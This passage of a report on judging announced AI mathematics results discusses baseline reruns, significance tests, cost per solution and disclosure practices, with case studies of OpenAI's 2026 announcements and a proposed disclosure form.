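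The same method also works on the failures already on record. Leaving out Astra's discovering attempts, the two models made six attempts at problem 74 and four at problem 126, and Sol had the only failure on each. If the two models had equal solve rates on each problem, the chance that both failures would be Sol's is 1/6 × 1/4, or about 0.04. This is much stronger evidence than the paired test's 0.5 because it takes into account that Astra solves these two problems reliably. But Astra's extra attempts had different budgets and set-ups, and a test devised after seeing the data deserves less trust than one registered in advance, so the $600 rerun would still be well worth doing.

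For a problem that the new model solves a third of the time, the baseline has to fail more often. An equally good model would fail seven times in a row with probability (2/3)⁷, or 0.06, and eight times with probability 0.04. So eight failures are needed. The table applies these calculations to all five problems. The limit is the $300 of the official run where that was enough for Astra, and otherwise the cost of its most expensive success:

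| Problem | Astra's record | Baseline failures needed | Limit per attempt | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 2 | $300 | $600 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 3 | $300 | $900 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 8 | $363 | $2,900 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 8 | $617 | $4,900 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 5 | $1,384 | $6,900 |

Sol's tokens cost about half as much as Astra's, so if Sol is the baseline, giving it the same number of tokens instead of the same amount of money would roughly halve these costs.

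The figures for the last three problems are too optimistic, because they are calculated as if Astra's observed solve rate were its true rate. Fisher's exact test accounts for the uncertainty in that rate. If Astra solved a problem in 1 of 3 attempts, the baseline would have to fail 57 times in a row to bring the p-value down to 0.05, which would cost about $20,700 for problem 548. Running both models again is cheaper. If each makes 15 attempts, and Astra succeeds in five while the baseline fails every time, the p-value is 0.04 and the cost is at most $10,900. The new attempts also give a fair estimate of Astra's rate, because they exclude the attempt that discovered the result.

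The planned test may be inconclusive if the baseline is worse than the new model but can still sometimes solve the problem. A baseline with a 10% solve rate has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, which would make the test inconclusive even if the new model's solve rate were 33%, more than three times as high. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each model needs roughly 50 attempts. For problem 548, that would cost up to about $36,000, more than the intended budget for a full run of the benchmark. Most laboratories could easily afford this, but an independent tester might do better to spend the money on problems like 74, which the new model solves nearly every time.

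The registered plan should state the number of attempts. A tester who keeps adding attempts until the p-value drops below 0.05 will find a difference between equal models too often. A tester who keeps running the old model until it succeeds once will nearly always conclude that it can solve the problem too.

### What each solution cost

The cost of a solution by Astra depends heavily on which attempts are counted. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate roughly $10,000 per solution, but that covers only the official run. Over all their attempts, they spent more than $220,000 to resolve five conjectures, or over $44,000 each.

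Much of the difference comes from what the extra money was spent on. The official run had already produced valid resolutions of problems 74, 126 and 1, though the one for problem 1 exceeded the benchmark's cost limit. The additional attempts resolved only two more conjectures, for at least $90,000 each. They included both repeats of problems that Astra had already solved and many failures on the other 63 problems. There were around 200 completed attempts in all, so the average attempt cost over $1,000, more than three times the benchmark's limit.

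Both figures are valid. The lower one estimates the cost of getting a solution from this list by giving each conjecture one cheap attempt, and the higher one is the average cost of a broader search. But a laboratory could make its new model look four times as economical as the old one, even if the models were identical, by reporting the lower figure for the new model and the higher figure for the old.

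If a model solves nothing, its cost per solution can't be measured, but its failures still set a lower limit on that cost. Sol's 68 failures are compatible, at the 95% level, with an average solve rate of up to 4.3% across the list. At that rate, a solution would cost about $7,000, less than Astra's $10,000. The official run therefore can't rule out that Sol produces solutions more cheaply than Astra, though Sol would have had to be quite unlucky to solve none.

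### Turning a score gap into a budget

When models solve enough problems to have scores well above zero, testers can express the gap between them as the extra budget that the older model would need to catch up. At the rate found on *OEIS Open*, about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, a lead of d points is worth a budget about 10^(d/10) times as large:

| Lead in percentage points | Equivalent increase in budget |
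|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times |
| 4 | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 10 times |
| 20 | 100 times |

A four-point lead, about the size of the gap between model generations on that benchmark, is therefore equivalent to spending about $500 per conjecture instead of $200. If a laboratory gave its new model three times the old model's budget, we would expect a four-point lead from the budget alone.

The conversion also magnifies errors in the scores. Suppose that, out of 100 conjectures, the new model alone resolves 12 and the old model alone resolves 8. The new model leads by four points, but the paired test gives a p-value of 0.5, the same as for Astra's lead of two to zero. A 95% interval for the new model's lead runs from about −5 to +13 points. Converted to budget, that means the new model could be worth anywhere from one third to 20 times the old model's spending.

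The rate of ten points per tenfold increase comes from little-studied conjectures about integer sequences and may not apply elsewhere. On the harder Erdős list, Sol would have scored zero in the official run at any limit up to $300, so that run can't be used to estimate a rate. Adamczewski and Bloom say they would welcome a systematic study of how the number of problems resolved on that list grows with the budget and the number of attempts.

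### How repeated attempts level off

Extra attempts may also stop helping. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) tested this by running GPT-5 32 times on 290 problems from the first three tiers of FrontierMath. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model can't get them right by guessing repeatedly. GPT-5 is now several generations old, but the study is still a useful example of how to measure the value of repetition:

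| Number of runs | Problems solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

GPT-5 solved some problems often and more than half of them never. If its chance had been an independent 29% on every problem, two runs would have solved about half of them and 32 runs practically all. Each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the one before, so Epoch AI estimated that the share solved would level off below 50%, though it acknowledged that the share might keep rising very slowly without limit.

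As a check, Epoch AI randomly picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times. It solved none. Epoch AI chose these problems partly because of the earlier 32 failures, so only the new attempts should count. They give an upper bound of 3% on GPT-5's success rate for each problem.

Epoch AI would count a problem as within a model's reach even if the model's success rate were very low. In its example, a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. The model would complete all ten in about one attempt in a thousand, and would need 709 attempts for a 50% chance of solving the problem.

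Because scores level off as runs are added, a score gap can't always be converted into a number of extra runs. GPT-5 could have made up a four-point gap after its first run with just one more. But if a newer model had led by four points after 16 runs, GPT-5 probably couldn't have caught up with any number of extra runs, because the estimated gains from all further doublings totalled only about two points.

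Epoch AI also combined these runs with 95 others from various models, and together they solved 57% of the problems at least once. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that nothing else had solved, while 16 ChatGPT Agent runs solved 14 such problems. Epoch AI thinks this is likely because ChatGPT Agent was the only one of these systems with a web search tool. Its apparent advantage may therefore come more from the tool than from the model.

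Epoch AI proposed using this record to interpret later scores. A new model that gains only on problems some earlier run had solved has become more reliable, while solving many that no earlier run had solved is a meaningful advance in capability. The same distinction applies to a single announced result, where it is fairly cheap to test. At $300 per attempt, running the previous model 32 times would cost at most $9,600. One success would show that the previous model could already solve the problem, while 32 failures would suggest that its solve rate is below about 9%.

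## Deciding what an announced result supports

Most readers of an announcement can't rerun anything, so they have to judge the result by what the laboratory disclosed. Four wordings cover most of what a laboratory might want to say, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

| Wording | Controls it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. An AI system solved this problem | A checked proof, a statement that matches the intended problem, and a search for earlier solutions |
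| 2. This model solved it unaided at this total cost | The same, plus an attempt log with every human message, the number of problems tried and the cost of the failures |
| 3. Earlier models failed under the same conditions | Named baselines with the same statement, prompts, tools and budget, a positive control, and enough failures to put a useful limit on their solve rates |
| 4. The new model solves such problems more often | A list chosen without regard to the outcomes, both models run on all of it or on a random sample, each in a set-up that suits it, and a test of the difference |

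The first wording is the existence claim, and the last two are versions of the attribution claim. "Unaided" means that nobody gave the model mathematical input after the first prompt. The total cost covers the whole search, including failed attempts.

The fourth wording can be true when the third is false. Suppose an old model solves 20 problems out of 100, a new one solves 40, and both solve the announced problem. The new model is clearly better at such problems, but it wasn't needed for the announced one. The reverse can happen if the old model fails on the announced problem but does as well as the new one on the rest.

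### The unit distance disproof

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, by rescaling the grid. He conjectured that this was essentially the best possible, so the exponent would always approach 1 as n grew. The model found sets of points, for infinitely many n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

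The proof generalises Erdős's construction. One can treat grid points as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers. Adding a number of absolute value 1 to a point moves it one unit, so a set has many unit distances if many such shifts lead from one of its points to another. In Erdős's rescaled grid, the number of useful shifts grows more slowly than any power of the number of points. The model used number systems of increasingly high degree, in which the number of points and the number of shifts both grow exponentially with the degree. The number of shifts is then at least a fixed positive power of the number of points, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

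There is little doubt about the first wording. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them published a simplified version with their comments. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues also report that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI says this was a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. "Unaided" therefore seems fair, although it rests on OpenAI's account.

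OpenAI gave much less information about the total search effort. It had run the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but the announcement doesn't give the size of the collection or the number of other problems the model solved. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, points out that the result doesn't show how many times an AI system wrongly claimed to have a proof. Wrong proofs are part of the search effort too, since experts have to spend time rejecting them.

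After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of compute and published the results as a chart. This is good practice, but such a chart can support the third wording only if it includes a named earlier model, run with the same prompt and a known number of attempts. The announcement's text mentions none of these, so the text alone supports at most the first wording, with "unaided" added.

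#### What the nine mathematicians say about difficulty

The problem's reputation doesn't fill the gap. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős offered $300 for a solution in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to construct a counterexample using number systems of bounded degree and made no progress.

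But Wood believes that the same group of experts could have found a counterexample a month earlier, in about the time they spent studying the model's solution. Nobody had a reason to assemble them. Bloom says a single mathematician would have needed a lot of time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove something Erdős believed, faith in generalising the grid to other number systems, and a good knowledge of class field theory, the branch of number theory that supplies the right systems. Few people meet all these requirements. They are probably less of an obstacle for any recent language model, since it was trained on a wide range of text and will work on an unpromising idea for as long as someone pays for it. This is a reason to try an older model before assuming that it would fail.

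Earlier papers also contained many of the ingredients. Alon and colleagues write that the argument relies crucially on ideas attributable, at least in retrospect, to several groups of number theorists. Wood objects that the model's paper didn't properly cite this closely related work. The combination was still new, and Tim Gowers would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

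A good rerun could also be based on how Gowers imagines measuring a proof's difficulty, by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. His rough formula is 2ᵏ + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert then needs. The first term grows quickly because an expert without the hints could try every possible series of that length. For the unit distance problem, his first two hints are to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. A third, which Sawin suggested, is to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping certain primes bounded.

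A tester could give the neutral question to GPT-5.5, which was already available in May 2026, first without hints and then with one, two or three of these hints. The model would get ten fresh attempts at each level and no internet access. If it succeeded without hints, the third wording would be false. If it needed all three and the new model needed none, testers would know roughly which steps the new model could take and the old one couldn't, which is more informative than knowing only that the old model failed repeatedly.

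### The ten results of August 2026

The cost of roughly $2,000 that OpenAI gave in August is for all ten results together. OpenAI was pricing the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also gives the figure as a total. The average is therefore about $200 per result, not the nearly $2,000 that Willison inferred. OpenAI used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, and at Astra's own prices the same tokens would cost nearer $4,000. Neither total includes writing the papers or translating the proofs into Lean.

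It also leaves out the failures. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reproduces a post in which Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that "yes we did try other major problems without success". Brown added that the model had solved no Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each, and that OpenAI hadn't spent much on any one problem. He didn't say how many problems OpenAI had tried.

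Marcus, in *Two critical updates re*, calls the ten results "a numerator without a denominator". For illustration, if OpenAI tried 20 problems and spent $200 on each, it solved half of them for $4,000, but if it tried 500, it solved 2% of them for $100,000. The announcement and Brown's post are compatible with either. As a remedy, Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, asks for a set of open problems chosen in advance on which every failure counts.

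OpenAI can report its failures when someone else chooses the problems, as it did in February when it gave an account of all ten First Proof problems, including the ones it thought it had got wrong. For the August results, the first wording is the strongest that its disclosures support. The statement that the system generated the mathematical arguments is some evidence for "unaided", but OpenAI published no prompts or attempt log that would let anyone check it.

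#### The dispute over credit

Mathematicians soon objected that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI had effectively plagiarised his research.

The other result concerns groups, which are sets of objects with a rule for combining them. A group is sofic if simpler, finite structures can approximate it in a particular way, and mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. Astra constructed one that isn't. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned at first, but he and his colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. He says these papers show that people weren't stuck. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper,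 called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

Fournier-Facio accepts that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and mainly blames the company's publicity. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and planned small updates to the paper that week. OpenAI also removed from its announcement the statement that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The company now states only that each result resolves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one.

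The missing credit doesn't make either proof less correct, so the first wording stands, but it does affect attribution. Papers from 2016 and 2019 are much older than any compared model's training cutoff, so Sol and Fable had as good a chance as Astra to learn from them. Newer training data is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's success on these two problems. But if most of the ideas were already in print, it is also more plausible that an older model could have combined them.

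### Alpöge's rerun with Claude Fable

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, ran Claude Fable on the same ten problems. In a post that thezvi reproduces, he wrote that he had solutions to half of them after 24 hours. He described the work as "totally autonomous", with a generic prompt, no internet access and precautions against leaks. The five problems were numbers 4 to 8 on OpenAI's list: Connes's rigidity conjecture, arithmetic circuit complexity, quantum parallel repetition, the closest vector problem and Ehrhart's volume conjecture. He thought the two models had found basically the same argument only on Ehrhart's conjecture. thezvi adds that both Sol and Fable have proved in ordinary chats that non-sofic groups exist, which would bring the total to six.

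How much control such a rerun needs depends on the conclusion it is meant to support. One success by an earlier model is enough to show that the third wording is false for a given problem, provided the proof is correct and nothing about the solution leaked. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so the public version can't have learned the August proofs in training. If Alpöge's five proofs are correct, OpenAI can't claim that Astra was necessary for those five problems.

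Measuring how far apart the models are takes much more. Alpöge would need to publish a complete attempt log. Someone outside both companies should check the proofs, ideally in Lean against the same formal statements OpenAI used. Attempts on the five problems that Fable hadn't solved after a day also need a stated budget, because an attempt still running isn't yet a failure.

Even a generic prompt can contain a hint in the problem statement, so the wording needs particular care. For Connes's conjecture, a tester can avoid a hint by asking for a proof or a disproof. Other results on the list are improved bounds, which are harder to state neutrally. For example, Astra proved a lower bound of order n⁴/log n for arithmetic formulas. Asking Fable for exactly that bound would reveal how much improvement is possible, but asking for any improvement might lead to a weaker result.

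Astra had already solved all ten problems. If the two models were equally good and each had a 50% chance of solving any of these problems in one attempt, Fable would still solve only about half of them. The same result would be expected if Astra could solve all ten every time and Fable could solve only five. To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would have to run Astra again on the same ten problems. Even if Astra then solved all ten and Fable solved the same five as before, the paired test would give a p-value of 0.06.

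Marcus suspects that OpenAI's real advance may have been finding out which open problems suit this kind of search. His idea can be tested by also giving Fable the problems Astra failed to solve. If Fable solved several of those, and about as many problems on the full list as Astra did, the ten announced problems would mostly reflect which model OpenAI happened to run first.

thezvi thinks that Astra might still be a large step, and compares it with Claude Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software. Other models can often find the same flaw when someone shows them the right piece of code, but they are much worse at finding it unprompted. This comparison is weaker for mathematics. Pointing a model at a few lines of code removes most of the search, whereas Astra and Fable both started from problems that specialists had already stated. Fable's advantage was mainly the knowledge, on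 Alpöge's part, that all ten were within reach of a model, and perhaps of which way each answer went.

One reported failure predates the announcement. Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of the quantum parallel repetition theorem in 2016, wrote that he had tried GPT-5.5 on the full version about a month earlier and that it didn't make much progress. Nobody knew the answer then, so hindsight couldn't have influenced the trial, but a single informal attempt with unknown settings is weak evidence of GPT-5.5's solve rate. Fable's reported success on the same problem suggests that any jump in ability came before Astra.

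thezvi concludes that OpenAI should have had a control group, with at least Sol on a similar budget. That seems right, and it would have been cheap. One attempt by Sol on each problem, with as many tokens as Astra used, would have cost about $2,000 in total.

### The October 2026 release

The 6 October release is much more informative about the search. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions include a result on the zeros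 of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. A reader should therefore not treat these results as if one model had produced them all under the same conditions.

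Dividing the 372 families by the 4,000 problems gives a solve rate of about 9%. This is a rough figure, since a family can contain partial progress or settle more than one question. Using all 722 results instead gives 18%, but that counts several papers about the same discovery as separate successes. OpenAI also published only the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems that aren't in the release.

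The compute figure needs a similar adjustment because it covers only the published results. If every one of the 4,000 problems used three hours, the whole run took about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, or 32 hours for each family of results. The true figure may be higher if the model worked longer on the problems it failed to solve.

Some of the existence claims still need checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that on 7 October, one day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean at that point. OpenAI deserves credit for the quick corrections, but they show that readers should apply the first wording to each result separately, not to the whole collection.

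For a result with a checked proof, the release comes close to supporting the second wording. OpenAI disclosed the size of the search, the typical human input and estimates of the compute. It would also need to disclose the cost of the failures, name the model and publish the prompts. International Business Times Australia reports that the prompts were not released. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI set up in September, had urged companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the compute. None of these accounts mentions a run of an earlier model on the 4,000 problems, so the release does not support the third or fourth wording.

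The number of FrontierMath Erdős conjectures resolved by OpenAI's release wouldn't be comparable with Astra's official score, which Astra earned under the benchmark's limits. That number is also not known exactly. Adamczewski and Bloom credit the release with many of the 17 conjectures solved by 29 October but give no separate count. Astra resolved five in Epoch AI's own attempts, so at least 12 solutions must have come from the release or from other people. The release can't have resolved more than 17, or 25% of the list.

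| | Unit distance, May | Ten results, August | October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | "A collection", no number | No number, but some failures acknowledged | About 4,000 |
| Cost | None in the text | About $2,000 in tokens for the ten successes | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for an average result |
| Human help with the mathematics | None after the prompt | None, according to OpenAI, but no log | None for nearly all results |
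| Prompts | Not in the announcement | Not published | Not published |
| Earlier models | Success rates for "our models", which the text doesn't name | None from OpenAI; a partial rerun by Alpöge | None reported |
| Strongest wording supported | First, plus "unaided" | First | First for checked results; second once OpenAI gives the model, prompts and total cost |

### What laboratories can fairly answer

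A correct proof is enough to support the first wording, even if the laboratory doesn't report how many problems it tried. The unit distance conjecture is false whether OpenAI tried ten problems or 10,000, and other mathematicians can use the construction either way. The second wording includes a total cost, which nobody can calculate without the failures, and the fourth gives a rate, which also depends on the number of problems tried.

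Reruns also cost money, which matters for the third and fourth wordings. If a single result took many agents and millions of dollars, demanding ten repeats with an older model would be unreasonable, and the laboratory can publish the result without comparing models. For the other announcements here, the expense is modest, and a laboratory with a long list doesn't need to repeat all of it.

Suppose OpenAI drew 400 of its 4,000 problems at random and ran an older model on each for three hours. That would take 1,200 hours of thinking, about a tenth of the estimate for the original run. At a solve rate of 9.3%, the new model would already have solved about 37 of the 400, and those solutions could count because the problems were chosen without regard to whether it had solved them. If the older model solved 24, including 18 of those 37, there would be 19 problems that only the new model solved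 and 6 that only the older model solved. The paired test would then give a p-value of about 0.015, decent evidence for the fourth wording.

Grading may be a bigger obstacle than computing. Many of the proofs have no Lean version, and an older model will probably produce wrong proofs that look convincing. OpenAI could keep the work manageable by using only problems with formal statements and requiring both models to write their proofs in Lean. The result would apply only to problems that people can easily state in Lean.

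The last objection is that outsiders can't test an unreleased model. This limits checks of the second wording and anything that requires a new run of that model. It matters much less for the third wording, because the models said to have failed are usually public. Alpöge needed only OpenAI's list of problems to begin his rerun, though the exact prompts would have improved it a lot. A laboratory can also give an outside group early access, as OpenAI did when Epoch AI tested Astra before its release. If it can't do that, it can register its problem list, keep a copy of the model and its logs, and invite a rerun later. Until then, outsiders have only the laboratory's word for the new model's solve rate, and the laboratory should say so in the announcement.

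### A disclosure form

A laboratory could publish the following page with each result, or once per batch. It should mark any entry it can't fill in as "unknown" or "withheld", because readers tend to take a blank as a zero.

| Entry | What to write | Needed from wording |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Exact statement, its source, and the part or variant solved | 1 |
| Proof | Who checked it, and whether any Lean code states the main theorem | 1 |
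| Earlier work | Date and method of the literature search, and the closest earlier results | 1 |
| Model | Name, version or checkpoint, and training cutoff | 2 |
| Problem list | Number of problems tried, how people chose them, and the date they fixed the list | 2 |
| Attempts | Number on this problem and on the whole list, including informal trials by staff | 2 |
| Failures | Problems left unsolved, and claimed proofs that turned out to be wrong | 2 |
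| Set-up | Full prompts, tools, scaffold, subagents and internet access | 2 |
| Human help | Every mathematical suggestion, choice among drafts and repair | 2 |
| Cost | Tokens and money for the successful attempt and for the whole search, with the prices used | 2 |
| Earlier models | Name, version and date of each run, and the reason for choosing that model | 3 |
| Equal conditions | Any difference in statement, prompt, tools, budget or human help | 3 |
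| Baseline results | Attempts, successes and positive controls for each model | 3 |
| Comparison list | Problems that both models attempted, and the rule for choosing them | 4 |
| Difference | Both solve rates, the problems that only one model solved, and an interval for the gap | 4 |
| Withheld entries | The reason for each, and any outsider who has seen the information | All |
| Claim | The strongest of the four wordings that the completed entries support | All |
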